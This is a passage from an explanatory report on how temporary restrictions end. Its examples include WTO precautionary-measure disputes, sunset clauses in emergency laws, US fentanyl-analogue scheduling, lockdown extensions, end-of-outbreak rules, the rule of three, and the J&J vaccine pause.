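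The panel ruled that even if the evidence had been insufficient in the first place, which it did not decide, Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time. On appeal, Japan argued that a measure should keep its protection under Article 5.7 if it met the first two requirements. The Appellate Body disagreed in 1999, ruling that the four requirements are cumulative and equally important, so a measure that fails any one of them loses the protection.

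The Appellate Body considered only about four of the 48 years, because the duty to review had existed only since the agreement took effect in January 1995. It ruled that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how difficult the information is to obtain and what kind of measure is at issue. Here the information was fairly easy to collect, and four years was too long. Japan abolished the tests for each variety at the end of 1999.

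This approach gives a government more time when the research is hard. But nobody knows in advance when the time will run out, because a tribunal decides only after another country complains.

### The European Union's hormone ban

The European Union tried to use Article 5.7 for a question that international experts thought they had settled. In 1998 it had lost a case over its ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone permanent and reclassified the ban on five others as provisional while it looked for more evidence. The United States and Canada kept the trade sanctions they had imposed over the original ban, and the European Union challenged the sanctions.

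International bodies had already assessed the five hormones, so the panel had to consider whether sufficient evidence could later become insufficient. In 2008 it accepted that it could, but only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the fundamental precepts of earlier knowledge. It found that the European Union had not shown this.

Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, criticised the test as much too demanding. New research can cast doubt on a safety assessment without overturning the science behind it. Lang proposed letting governments act once new evidence gives them good reason to doubt the earlier assessment's reliability.

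Later that year the Appellate Body also rejected the panel's test as too inflexible. It ruled that a government may act provisionally when new evidence from a respected source casts doubt on whether the older evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. It found that the panel had consulted two experts too closely connected with the international assessments in dispute. This made the panel's factual findings unreliable, so the Appellate Body did not decide whether the ban on the five hormones was lawful. In 2009 the European Union and the United States agreed on a quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the ban remained in force.

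After the case, a government can reopen a scientific question without a fundamental change in the science, but no tribunal has ruled on how much research the European Union had to do as a condition of its provisional ban.

### Should a failure to do research end the protection?

Under the rulings, a provisional measure adopted for good reasons loses the protection of Article 5.7 if the government then neglects the research. Lang argues that the government should instead be in breach of a separate duty, and that the remedy should be to make it do the research.

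Lang's most practical argument is that a danger does not shrink because officials have failed to study it. If an additive gave good grounds for concern last year and nobody has studied it since, consumers still need protection. Some governments may also be unable to afford the research. A rule that ends the protection can therefore put the public at risk because its government did not do the research.

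The wording of Article 5.7 also supports Lang. Under its first sentence, a member "may" adopt provisional measures where evidence is insufficient, and under a separate sentence, members "shall" seek information and review the measure. The drafters could have written "provided that" if they had wanted the second sentence to be a condition of the first.

It is also illogical to make a government that can no longer rely on Article 5.7 base its measure on a risk assessment, as the ordinary rule requires, when the measure was provisional because the evidence did not permit one. Lang adds that the rulings give governments poor guidance. The panel in the fruit case never decided whether the evidence was insufficient, so Japan could not know whether doing the research would have allowed it to keep its tests.

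The United States gave the main reply during the fruit case, arguing that if a member could skip the research and keep the measure, Article 5.7 would be "drained of content" and provisional measures could last indefinitely. Lang considers this overstated because the member would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient and that it had relied on the information available. Lang would also add closer supervision of the research after a ruling.

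The first of those safeguards is weaker than it looks, because a government that does no research helps keep the evidence insufficient. It may also have little reason to do the research. Japan's variety tests, for example, burdened foreign exporters while sheltering Japanese growers from competition. A lockdown, by contrast, burdens voters, who can press the government to find an answer.

In the earlier two-period example of option value, a low chance of learning the answer was a reason not to start a restriction, but not a reason to lift one already in force. The threat that a measure will end is useful, but actually ending it can do harm.

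The rulings can accommodate this to some extent. A losing government has to comply with the agreement, which does not always mean withdrawing the measure, and it usually gets time to do so, which it could use to do the missing research. Lang accepts that this might help, but notes that the law is unclear on whether late research cures the breach. A ruling that set a deadline for the research, and ended the measure only if the government missed it, would protect the public in the meantime and still give the government a reason to do the research.

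### The General Food Law

Article 7 of the European Union's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, lets authorities adopt provisional measures when an assessment of the available information has identified a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures apply while authorities wait for the information needed for a more comprehensive assessment. They must be proportionate and no more restrictive of trade than the chosen level of health protection requires.

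Article 7 is easier to invoke than Article 5.7 because it covers uncertainty as well as a shortage of evidence. If a hundred good studies of a food colouring reach conflicting conclusions, a regulator may have enough evidence for a risk assessment under WTO law but still be uncertain. It could then impose a provisional ban that satisfies Article 7 and still lose a trade dispute over imports.

Article 7 also imposes a weaker duty to do research than Article 5.7, which requires governments to seek the missing information. Article 7 requires a review but does not expressly require anyone to carry out or pay for studies. A manufacturer that wants a ban lifted may have a strong reason to pay for them, but when many small firms use an ingredient, each may wait for the others to pay.

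The rule on timing is more precise than the WTO's. Authorities must review the measure within a reasonable period that depends on the nature of the risk and the type of information needed. A suspected bacterium in a batch of cheese might call for a review within days, when the laboratory cultures are ready, while a suspected carcinogen might call for one after several years of animal studies. This ties the review date to when the evidence is expected, unlike the WHO's fixed three months. But the review need not end the measure, and the restriction does not lapse if the authority misses the review.

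## What happens when emergency measures reach their expiry date

A temporary measure often outlasts its first end date. The World Health Organization has been extending its polio recommendations since 2014, and national legislatures have often extended emergency laws. Legislatures usually set the end date with a sunset clause, a time limit written into the law itself. Supporters then usually need a majority to keep the law in force, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it.

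The legal scholar Sean Molloy outlined the history of expiry clauses in Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). From 1689 the English Parliament, and later the British one, passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus, which protects people from unlawful detention. Each act had an expiry date, and until 1777 they lasted five months on average. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, which he took to be the length of a generation.

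### Who has to act

Sunset clauses differ in who can renew the law and what happens if nobody acts. Some laws have no expiry date and require only a review.

| Design | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime | The law ends, as this one did in March 1801, and legislators need a new law to bring it back |
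| Renewal by vote | Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001, whose investigative powers both houses could extend for up to five years | The powers end |
| Renewal by ministers | Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, whose main powers a minister could extend by a year at a time | The powers end, but a minister can start the renewal with an order |
| Periodic review without expiry | The European Union's rule on provisional food safety measures | The measure continues |

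Legislators can combine an expiry date with an option to extend. Under the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, most provisions were to expire after two years. Ministers could end them sooner or extend them by six months, and Parliament had to review the act every six months. The powers in the equivalent Irish act were to end on 9 November 2020 unless both houses voted to continue them. Most of the Scottish act was to expire after six months, and the Scottish Parliament could extend it twice, by six months each time.

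### The British, Irish and Scottish acts

At each six-monthly review of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, the House of Commons decided on all the temporary provisions together. It kept them in September 2020 by 330 votes to 24, after a 90-minute debate, and in March 2021 by 484 votes to 76. In October 2021 it kept them without a formal vote. Ministers ended some provisions early, and most of the others lapsed at the two-year limit in March 2022. Ministers extended a few, on court hearings, inquests and sick pay, by six months.

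Because the vote covered the whole package, MPs could not reject one bad power on its own. One part of the act let officials detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 44 charges brought under the act and found them all wrong. The Commons still kept the power at its next two reviews, and ministers did not remove it for England until late 2021.

The reviews also did not cover the most intrusive restrictions. England's lockdown rules were made mainly under a public health act of 1984, which has no sunset clause. Ministers gave each set of rules an end date but could replace those rules with new ones. If MPs had voted down the Coronavirus Act, the lockdown would have continued.

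The Irish parliament extended its emergency powers several times before they lapsed at the end of March 2022. Scotland's powers were supposed to last no more than 18 months, which Molloy called "the absolute limit". As that limit approached in 2021, the Scottish Parliament passed a new act that carried many of the powers into 2022, and it later made some of them permanent. Because a legislature can always pass another law, a sunset clause that forbids renewal makes extending the powers more laborious but can't prevent it.

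### Renewal without much scrutiny

Molloy worries most that a sunset clause can help emergency powers become normal. The clause reassures legislators who would otherwise oppose a bill, and the bill's supporters can later try to remove the end date. For example, the US Congress passed a tax cut in 2001 that was due to end in 2010. The House of Representatives later voted to make one part of it, the repeal of the estate tax, permanent.

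When an emergency measure reaches its end date, the review may be brief. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to renew the British power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Four members spoke, including the minister asking for the renewal. In 2006, 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which let the government restrict suspects' movements without a trial. Parliament renewed that act every year until it replaced it in 2011. Parliamentary procedure often limits renewal debates to an hour and a half. In the United States, 16 sections of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were originally due to expire in 2005. Congress renewed the act several times after what Molloy calls very limited evaluation.

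Frequent reviews take up legislators' time, but six months is a long time between reviews in an epidemic. It is also unclear who should do the reviewing. Members of a governing party may defend their ministers' record, while an independent expert has no democratic mandate. Molloy (2021) concluded in *Approach with Caution* that, without effective review, sunset clauses can make it easier to give governments emergency powers and can fail to stop those powers from becoming normal.

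Defenders of sunset clauses argue that they are a necessary minimum, because without one a government need not ask for its powers again. In Canada, for example, a Conservative government asked parliament in February 2007 to extend two sets of anti-terrorism powers by three years. The opposition parties defeated the motion, and the powers expired on 1 March. The opposition included the Liberals, who had been in office when parliament created the powers. Without the clause, the opposition would have had to pass a repeal through both houses.

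Canada's government had no majority of its own. A government with a secure majority can renew a power as easily as it can block a repeal, so an expiry clause matters most when the government is weak, or when ministers no longer want the power but would rather not be seen repealing it.

Molloy accepts that sunset clauses are useful, and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which works with parliaments, considers them effective only if legislators draft them well and carry out a substantive review. The two positions differ mainly on whether the clause leads legislators to grant powers they would otherwise have refused. The Coronavirus Act passed through the Commons in one day without a formal vote, so it would almost certainly have passed with no end date, in which case the clause could only help. A sunset clause is more dangerous in a closely divided legislature, where the promise of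 an end date may decide the vote.

In Molloy's examples, legislators often renew emergency powers, but he chose those examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often renewal happens in general. Even a full count would be hard to interpret without a record of what legislators knew when they voted, because a legislature that renews a power while the danger continues may be using the expiry clause as intended.

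### Fentanyl-related substances: the 2018 order

The United States' control of fentanyl-related substances is well documented because Congress ordered a study of the restriction and officials tested some of the drugs while it was in force. Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors use it for severe pain, but illegally made fentanyl has caused a large share of American overdose deaths. An illicit chemist can slightly change the molecule to produce an analogue, a related drug that may be harmless or far more potent and is not yet listed in any law.

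American law divides controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug to a schedule permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally needs a scientific evaluation by the health department. The evaluation covers eight factors, including the drug's effects on the body and its risk to public health. Illicit chemists were creating analogues of controlled drugs faster than officials could evaluate them.

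On 6 February 2018 the DEA used an emergency power to place the whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the audit office of Congress, the order covered any unlisted substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. Thousands of possible chemicals fit that description, and most had never turned up on the illegal market. The emergency power required the DEA to consider only three of the eight factors required for permanent scheduling, but the order could last only two years, or three if permanent scheduling was under way.

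The DEA had used temporary control successfully before. In 1985 it temporarily controlled two fentanyl analogues because of their chemical structure, and in 1986 it released them because further study had found no evidence of abuse potential. In September 2002 it placed the drug TFMPP in Schedule I, then released it 18 months later when the health department did not recommend permanent control. Officials had only one or two known chemicals to study in these cases, whereas the 2018 order covered a class too large to study.

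### What the testing showed

In February 2020 the DEA asked the health department to evaluate the entire class, though a senior health official had told Congress a month earlier that this might not be feasible. The department made more progress with individual substances. By March 2021 it had evaluated 15 and found that all had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

By the end of that year the results were more mixed. Throckmorton (2021), a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a House subcommittee that the agency had concluded a finding on the whole class was "not possible". There were too many substances, the agency had data on fewer than 30 of them, and some of those did not activate the receptor through which opioids do most of their harm. One of the just over 25 substances the FDA had studied even seemed to block the receptor, which is how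 naloxone, the standard drug for reversing an overdose, works (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The Overdose Crisis*, 2021).

Officials estimated that chemists could make as many as 4,800 substances in the class, so they had studied about half of one percent. The sample was also unrepresentative, because they mostly studied substances that had appeared on the illegal market, and traffickers choose drugs that work. The first 15 were all dangerous, but this is weak evidence about the thousands that nobody had sold. It does suggest that analogues which reach the street are usually dangerous, which mattered more to the police.

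The restriction made research harder. Scientists who want to study a Schedule I drug need approval from their institution, their state and the DEA, and some told GAO that the whole process could take more than a year. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class in the first two years, and its median review took about two months. But these figures exclude anyone the paperwork discouraged from applying.

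### What Congress asked for

When the order was about to expire in February 2020, Congress extended it to 6 May 2021 and asked GAO to study its effects. GAO's April 2021 report set out three options: let the order lapse, make it permanent, or make it permanent with changes, such as easing research and lifting controls on harmless substances faster.

Laboratories reported 7,058 police encounters in 2016 and 2017 with analogues that no schedule listed by name. Encounters with this group fell by only about 17%, to 5,852, in 2018 and 2019. Supporters of the order could point to a drop of 89%, to 787, but that figure leaves out 11 common analogues that the DEA had listed individually shortly before the order. Those 11 accounted for the other 5,065 encounters.

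China also placed fentanyl-related substances under class-wide control in May 2019, which makes the effect of the American order still harder to isolate. GAO did not try to determine the cause of the fall. Westlake (2023), a supporter of permanent control, testified that the creation of new fentanyl-related substances had "ground to a halt internationally". But the DEA's count of such substances had risen from 27 by 2019 to 36 by the time of the testimony, so "slowed" would have been more accurate.

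Opponents argued that the order had failed because people kept dying. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that more than 93,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2020, while the order was in force. This is also weak evidence, because the order did not cover fentanyl itself, which was already controlled. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its analogues fell. That could have happened because the order worked or because traffickers found ordinary fentanyl easier to obtain.

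Prosecutors seldom used the order, bringing only eight cases under it by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) lists two people sentenced for trafficking fentanyl-related substances in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl. It has no figures for later years because the agencies do not generally record whether a case involved the order or an analogue listed by name. The low numbers could mean that the order deterred traffickers or that it was unnecessary. Better records would have shown Congress how often prosecutors used the power it kept extending, though not which explanation was right.

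### Ten extensions and a permanent law

Congress extended the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances ten times. Some extensions were too short for anyone to learn much. On the morning of a December 2021 hearing, members introduced a spending bill that moved the end date by three weeks, from 28 January to 18 February 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances* records a longer extension, from December 2022, that lasted two years. The tenth, also in a spending law, ran to 30 September 2025.

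An extension in a spending bill is hard to oppose, because a legislator who votes against it also votes against funding the government. Expiry also sounded alarming. At the hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, warned that the substances would be "street legal" if the order lapsed.

That was an exaggeration. Under a 1986 law, prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a listed one and the seller intends people to consume it. They had prosecuted fentanyl analogues this way before 2018, but they had to prove the similarity in each case with expert witnesses, and juries could disagree about the same drug. Expiry would have made prosecutions slower and less certain, and freed harmless substances from control.

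Most officials agreed that the class should stay in Schedule I but disagreed about penalties and how to correct mistakes. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed making class-wide control permanent. If the health department found that a substance had little or no potential for abuse, the Justice Department would have 90 days to remove it from the schedules or move it to a lower one. Courts could then reduce the sentences of people convicted of offenses involving it. The proposal also exempted most cases from mandatory minimum sentences. Republicans objected to the exemption, while many civil rights groups opposed class-wide control altogether. The groups told congressional leaders that it would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities in prisons (Human Rights Watch, *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances*, 2021).

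On 16 July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I with no end date, nearly seven and a half years after the two-year order began. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the act applies mandatory minimum sentences to large quantities and provides no expedited way to remove a substance from the schedule. The DEA can still remove one through the ordinary process, which requires an eight-factor evaluation. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana calculated that decisions on petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average.

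The evidence did shape the law's research rules. Scientists had complained about delays, and federal agencies had recommended simplifying the rules since 2019. Under the act, a scientist already approved to study drugs in the two strictest schedules can begin federally funded work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the government. Congress also asked the Justice Department's inspector general to report within a year on research with fentanyl under the new procedure.

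The evidence had little influence on whether control became permanent. The finding that some substances in the class were inactive had been public since 2021. It supported a fast process for removing low-risk substances from control, but Congress did not include one. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* went further, arguing from the same finding for testing substances one by one instead of controlling the class. That would have again let traffickers sell new substances before they were controlled. A fast removal process would have hindered law enforcement little, since it would have freed only substances that the health department had found to pose little risk.

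The time limit forced Congress to return to the subject, but it did not make anyone produce the missing evidence. Under the emergency power alone, the order would have ended after three years at most, because the DEA could not make it permanent without an evaluation that the FDA considered impossible. Congress replaced that rule with one that keeps the whole class banned except for substances individually shown to merit release, which is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

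### When the end date moves

An announced end date also affects how people behave under a restriction. On 9 March 2020 the Italian government announced a national lockdown until 3 April, which it later extended to 13 April and then to 3 May. For *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (2023), Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 894, 891 and 912 Italians in mid-March, early April and late April.

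Respondents said when they expected the lockdown to end. They then considered, in random order, extensions of a few weeks, a few months and an indefinite period, and said whether each would make them isolate more, less or as much as before. In every scenario, between 63% and 70% said they would isolate as much as before. The share who said they would isolate less rose from 12.4% for a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite extension.

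People's response to an extension depended on what they had expected. The table shows the ratio of people who would change their behaviour to people who would carry on as before, scaled to equal 1 for those who faced the extension they had expected.

| Extension compared with expectation | Would isolate less | Would isolate more |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| Shorter | 0.99 | 1.11 |
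| As expected | 1 | 1 |
| Longer | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| Much longer | 2.03 | 0.69 |

An extension much longer than expected roughly doubled the ratio of people who would isolate less. Good news did not have a matching benefit, since the increases in the top two rows of the last column are small or statistically uncertain. The effect was strongest among people who had believed the official date, for whom any extension raised the ratio to about 2.7.

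Only 2.8% of respondents in the first survey expected the lockdown to end on the official date, compared with nearly 40% in the third. The first extension therefore surprised few people, while a further one in May would have surprised many. Location data from about 170,000 mobile phones partly fit this pattern. Physical proximity between people stayed near its minimum after the first extension and rose after the second, although better weather and falling case numbers could also explain the rise.

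The surveys measured intentions, which people do not always act on. Briscese and colleagues also could not assign expectations at random. People who expect a lockdown to end soon may take the virus less seriously, which could explain why they intend to isolate less. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for how many precautions people were already taking and, in the first survey, for their fear of infection. The effect shrank but remained when they also controlled for the expectations themselves.

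If the measures are only just holding an epidemic back, even a small loss of compliance can let it grow again, as in the earlier example of four layers. A government that announces an early end date and then misses it may therefore need a longer lockdown than one that was frank at the start.

A time limit can make an emergency measure harder to extend, but it can also make it easier to introduce, because people may accept an intrusive measure more readily if they know it will end. When the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues surveyed people in Britain in spring 2020, more of them accepted phone tracking to find infected people's contacts if the tracking had an explicit time limit. These surveys were about a measure that had not begun, while the Italian ones were about a lockdown that people were already living under.

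Briscese and colleagues advise governments to say from the outset that they may extend the measures, and ideally to name the indicators they will use to decide, such as how full hospitals are. People could then follow the figures themselves and would be less surprised by an extension.

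## How much evidence is enough to lift a restriction

If a government promises to follow an indicator, such as how full its hospitals are, its evidence condition is incomplete until it also says what level would end the restriction, who decides when the country has reached that level, and what happens if the figures never arrive.

### Writing the condition

In February 2021 the British government published a plan for lifting England's third lockdown in four steps. Before each step, ministers would check that vaccination was on schedule, that vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths, that infections did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and that no new variant had fundamentally changed the risks. The steps were at least five weeks apart, because the effects of each took about four weeks to show up in the data and people needed a week's notice before the next.

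The plan specified what ministers would measure and who would judge the results, but its tests contained no numbers. When the Delta variant spread, ministers postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July, then confirmed the new date while infections were still rising. They may have been right both times, but nobody outside the government could check either decision against a stated threshold.

Health authorities usually set more exact conditions for declaring an outbreak over. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Cholera in South Sudan required seven weeks without a new reported case, and yellow fever in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo required six months. For meningitis in Nigeria, weekly cases had to stay below an alert threshold for eight weeks. Allowing some cases makes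 sense there because the disease returns every year.

All these conditions depend on somebody looking for cases, since a district without a laboratory may report none even if it has some. The polio committee had this problem when nobody was testing Afghan samples. A condition should therefore specify a minimum amount of testing as well as a maximum number of cases.

The authority should also name the weaker evidence it will accept if the best evidence does not come. A ministry might promise to base its decision on a national blood survey, but to use hospital admissions if the survey is not ready within three months. Evidence can also go out of date, as when a new variant replaces the one researchers studied or a developer updates an AI model after testing.

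### The 42-day rule for Ebola

WHO recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The count starts when the last known patient tests negative for the second time or, if the patient died, is safely buried. The 42 days are twice the longest incubation period, which WHO takes to be 21 days. Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within the first 21 days, and the second 21 days leave a margin for error.

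*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often the rule would be wrong. Its model uses the dates of recorded cases, the number of people each patient tends to infect, and the usual interval between a patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infect. It reconstructs many possible chains of infection and calculates the chance that more cases will follow. The paper applies the model to two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

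| Outbreak | Cases | Risk of further cases when the authorities declared it over | How much sooner the risk fell below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likati, 2017 | 8 | 0.12% | 12 days |
| Équateur, 2020 | 130 | 0.01% | 23 days |

By this estimate, the 42-day rule was very safe in both outbreaks but somewhat slow. A similar rule applies to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* cites an estimate that South Korea declared its MERS outbreak over at least a week later than necessary.

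*Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* points out that the threshold depends on how much risk policymakers will accept, so whether 1% would be a better standard is a policy question. In Likati, the last 12 days of waiting lowered the risk of a new case after the declaration from 1% to 0.12%. Those days were worthwhile if such a case would do more harm than about 1,400 days of the emergency measures (12 ÷ 0.0088). That is possible with a disease that has killed between 25% and 90% of patients in different outbreaks, so the longer wait was not clearly a mistake.

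Djaafara and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the 42-day rule is too short. They simulated outbreaks in which health workers missed some cases, and a missed patient can keep the virus circulating after the last known patient has recovered. Liberia's epidemic was declared over three times in 2015–2016 before it really ended. Survivors can also occasionally pass on the virus through sex long after they recover.

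Djaafara and colleagues propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's first symptoms, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance before the official end. In most of their simulations, this gave more than 95% confidence that the outbreak was over. Because the count begins with the first symptoms, it doesn't start earlier if the patient dies quickly. In Likati, the authorities declared the outbreak over 52 days after the last patient's symptoms began, so the proposal would have added 11 days. In Équateur, where they waited 67 days, it would have allowed a preliminary declaration four days sooner.

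The two studies differ mainly in what they assume about missed cases. Hart and colleagues work from recorded cases, so their very low risks apply only if health workers found nearly everyone who was ill. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* also criticises the fixed 42-day wait for ignoring how many cases go unreported. A country with good surveillance could reasonably end the wait earlier than one without it.

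The 90 days of surveillance also reduce the evidence needed for the first declaration. If health workers can find a new case within days and bring the measures back, lifting them too soon does less harm. An authority should demand less proof before lifting a restriction that it can quickly restore, provided it keeps monitoring the threat.

### The rule of three

The Ebola rule treats a run of days without a case as evidence of safety. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such a run can show. Suppose that each trial, such as one injection of a vaccine, has the same small chance p of causing harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

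(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a risk is probably below three divided by the number of trials completed without harm. After 300 such trials, the risk is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If harm occurs during the trials, more are needed.

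| Risk to rule out | Trials needed with no harmful event | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

An authority that plans for exactly 30,000 trials may reject something that is safe enough. If the true risk is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, there is a 78% chance of at least one harmful event during the trials. Something will usually pass the test only if its true risk is far below the limit. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no harmful events is 74%.

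The rule also assumes that doctors notice every case of harm. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. The bound applies only to people like those in the trials, so results from 30,000 healthy adults are weak evidence about the risk to newborn babies.

Before adopting a standard of proof, an authority can use the rule of three to check whether anyone could meet it. If 500 patients a month undergo a procedure, it will take at least five years to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. An authority that plans to wait for such evidence should therefore justify a restriction lasting at least five years.

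### Restrictions that hide the evidence

Collecting evidence takes longer when the restriction itself prevents the exposures that would provide it. If a restriction stops a fraction c of exposures, collecting the same number takes 1/(1 − c) times as long. Suppose people would normally be exposed to a suspected hazard 1,000 times a day. Without a restriction, the 30,000 exposures take a month. Stopping 90% of exposures extends the wait to ten months, stopping 99% extends it to more than eight years, and a complete ban prevents the evidence from ever being collected.

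So the restrictions that protect people best can also be the hardest to lift on the basis of evidence. There are several ways around this problem, but each has a weakness.

One option is to lift a single layer at a time. In the earlier example, four layers held R at 0.82, and removing the 20% layer raised it to 1.02. Suppose an authority lifts that layer when there are 100 new cases in each generation of infection. Four generations later, about 20 days, there will be about 110 new cases per generation if the layer cut transmission by 20%, and 45 if it did nothing. The difference is easy to see, and even in the worse case the outbreak has hardly grown. If the authority had lifted all four layers at once, there would be about 8,100 new cases per generation.

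However, the method works badly when there are few cases, which is when lifting a restriction is safest. If the authority started from five cases instead of 100, it would have to distinguish two cases from about five, a difference that could easily be chance. It may have to wait much longer between steps or combine the figures from many districts.

Researchers can also lift a restriction for a small group. In December 2020 a team in Barcelona recruited about 1,000 volunteers and chose at random who could attend an indoor concert. Everyone had tested negative that day, and those who went in wore masks. Eight days later, none of the 465 people who attended had tested positive, compared with two of the 495 who did not. By the rule of three, the trial ruled out a risk of infection above about 1 in 155. This was good evidence that such a concert would not cause a mass outbreak while infections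 in the city were at that level, but it could not show that the risk was small enough for concerts every night. Small trials are best at detecting common harms, such as infections, and seldom include enough people to measure the risk of death.

Evidence can also come from places that did not impose the restriction. Sweden kept schools open for younger children in spring 2020. Among its 1.95 million children aged 1 to 16, 15 needed intensive care for COVID-19 or its complications between March and June, and none died of it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5 per million on their risk of death over those months. Governments that had closed their schools could not have obtained this figure from their own data.

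But only some Swedish children had caught the virus by June, so the risk per infection could have been higher. The figures also do not show how many adults the children infected. Countries that restrict less may differ in other ways, such as how crowded their homes are. A government that relies on such evidence also depends on other people having taken the risk.

### Three restrictions held for evidence

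How long a government takes to lift a restriction depends partly on whether the evidence exists and partly on the conditions it set for doing so. The table compares three American cases, one with two separate pauses.

| Restriction | Evidence or event awaited | When it existed | When the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, paused 13 April 2021 | How common a rare clotting disorder was, and who was at risk | Within ten days | 23 April 2021 |
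| Blood donation by gay and bisexual men, barred from the 1980s | Whether testing and a shorter wait, and later individual questions, would keep blood safe | For a shorter wait, between about 2002 and 2010; for individual questions, by the early 2020s | 2015, 2020 and 2023 |
| Funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous, paused October 2014 | An assessment of risks and benefits, then a new policy | Relative risks in 2016; absolute risks never | December 2017 |
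| A broader range of such research, suspended from May 2025 | A new policy, guidance and a review body | Policy in July 2026 | Still suspended in early September 2026 |

#### The vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Six women had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelet levels, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

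The clinical trial had been too small to measure the risk of these clots. It vaccinated about 22,000 people, so even if none had developed clots, it would have ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 7,300. The pause let the agencies use the evidence from millions of doses already given. Symptoms usually began within two weeks of vaccination, so many of the remaining cases among recent recipients would soon appear. The announcement prompted doctors to look for these cases and warned them against treating the clots with heparin, a standard drug that might make this disorder worse.

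The CDC's advisers met the next day but postponed their vote because they wanted more data. By their second meeting, on 23 April, there were 15 confirmed cases among about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died. Thirteen were women under 50, for whom the risk was about 7 per million doses. A trial would need more than 400,000 women of that age to rule out a risk of that size. The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause that day with a warning about the clots.

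The agencies ended the pause even though the evidence had confirmed the danger, because they now knew roughly how large it was. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases of the disorder and prevent about 300 hospital admissions for COVID-19. The comparison changed as other vaccines became plentiful. In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

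Ten days was enough because the vaccine had already reached millions of people, the harm appeared quickly, and a reporting system was in place. The advisers also had a date for their next meeting, and the danger of delay was obvious while hundreds of Americans a day were dying of COVID-19.

#### Four decades of blood donation rules

The United States began excluding gay and bisexual men from giving blood in 1983, when the government asked men at higher risk of AIDS not to donate. From 1985 the FDA's policy covered any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977. The case for the policy was strong at first. HIV was spreading fast among gay men, and the tests introduced that year could miss an infection for weeks. Contaminated blood products had infected about half of all Americans with haemophilia.

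The danger that remains after testing comes mostly from the window period, the time between infection and the first positive test:

Risk per donation ≈ yearly rate of new infections among donors × window period in years

Suppose two in every 100,000 donors catch HIV each year. If a test misses infections for the first 45 days, about 1 donation in 400,000 would be infectious but test negative. If this window is ten days, about 1 in 1.8 million would be. By about 2002, American blood banks were testing for the virus's genetic material, which had shortened the window to roughly ten days.

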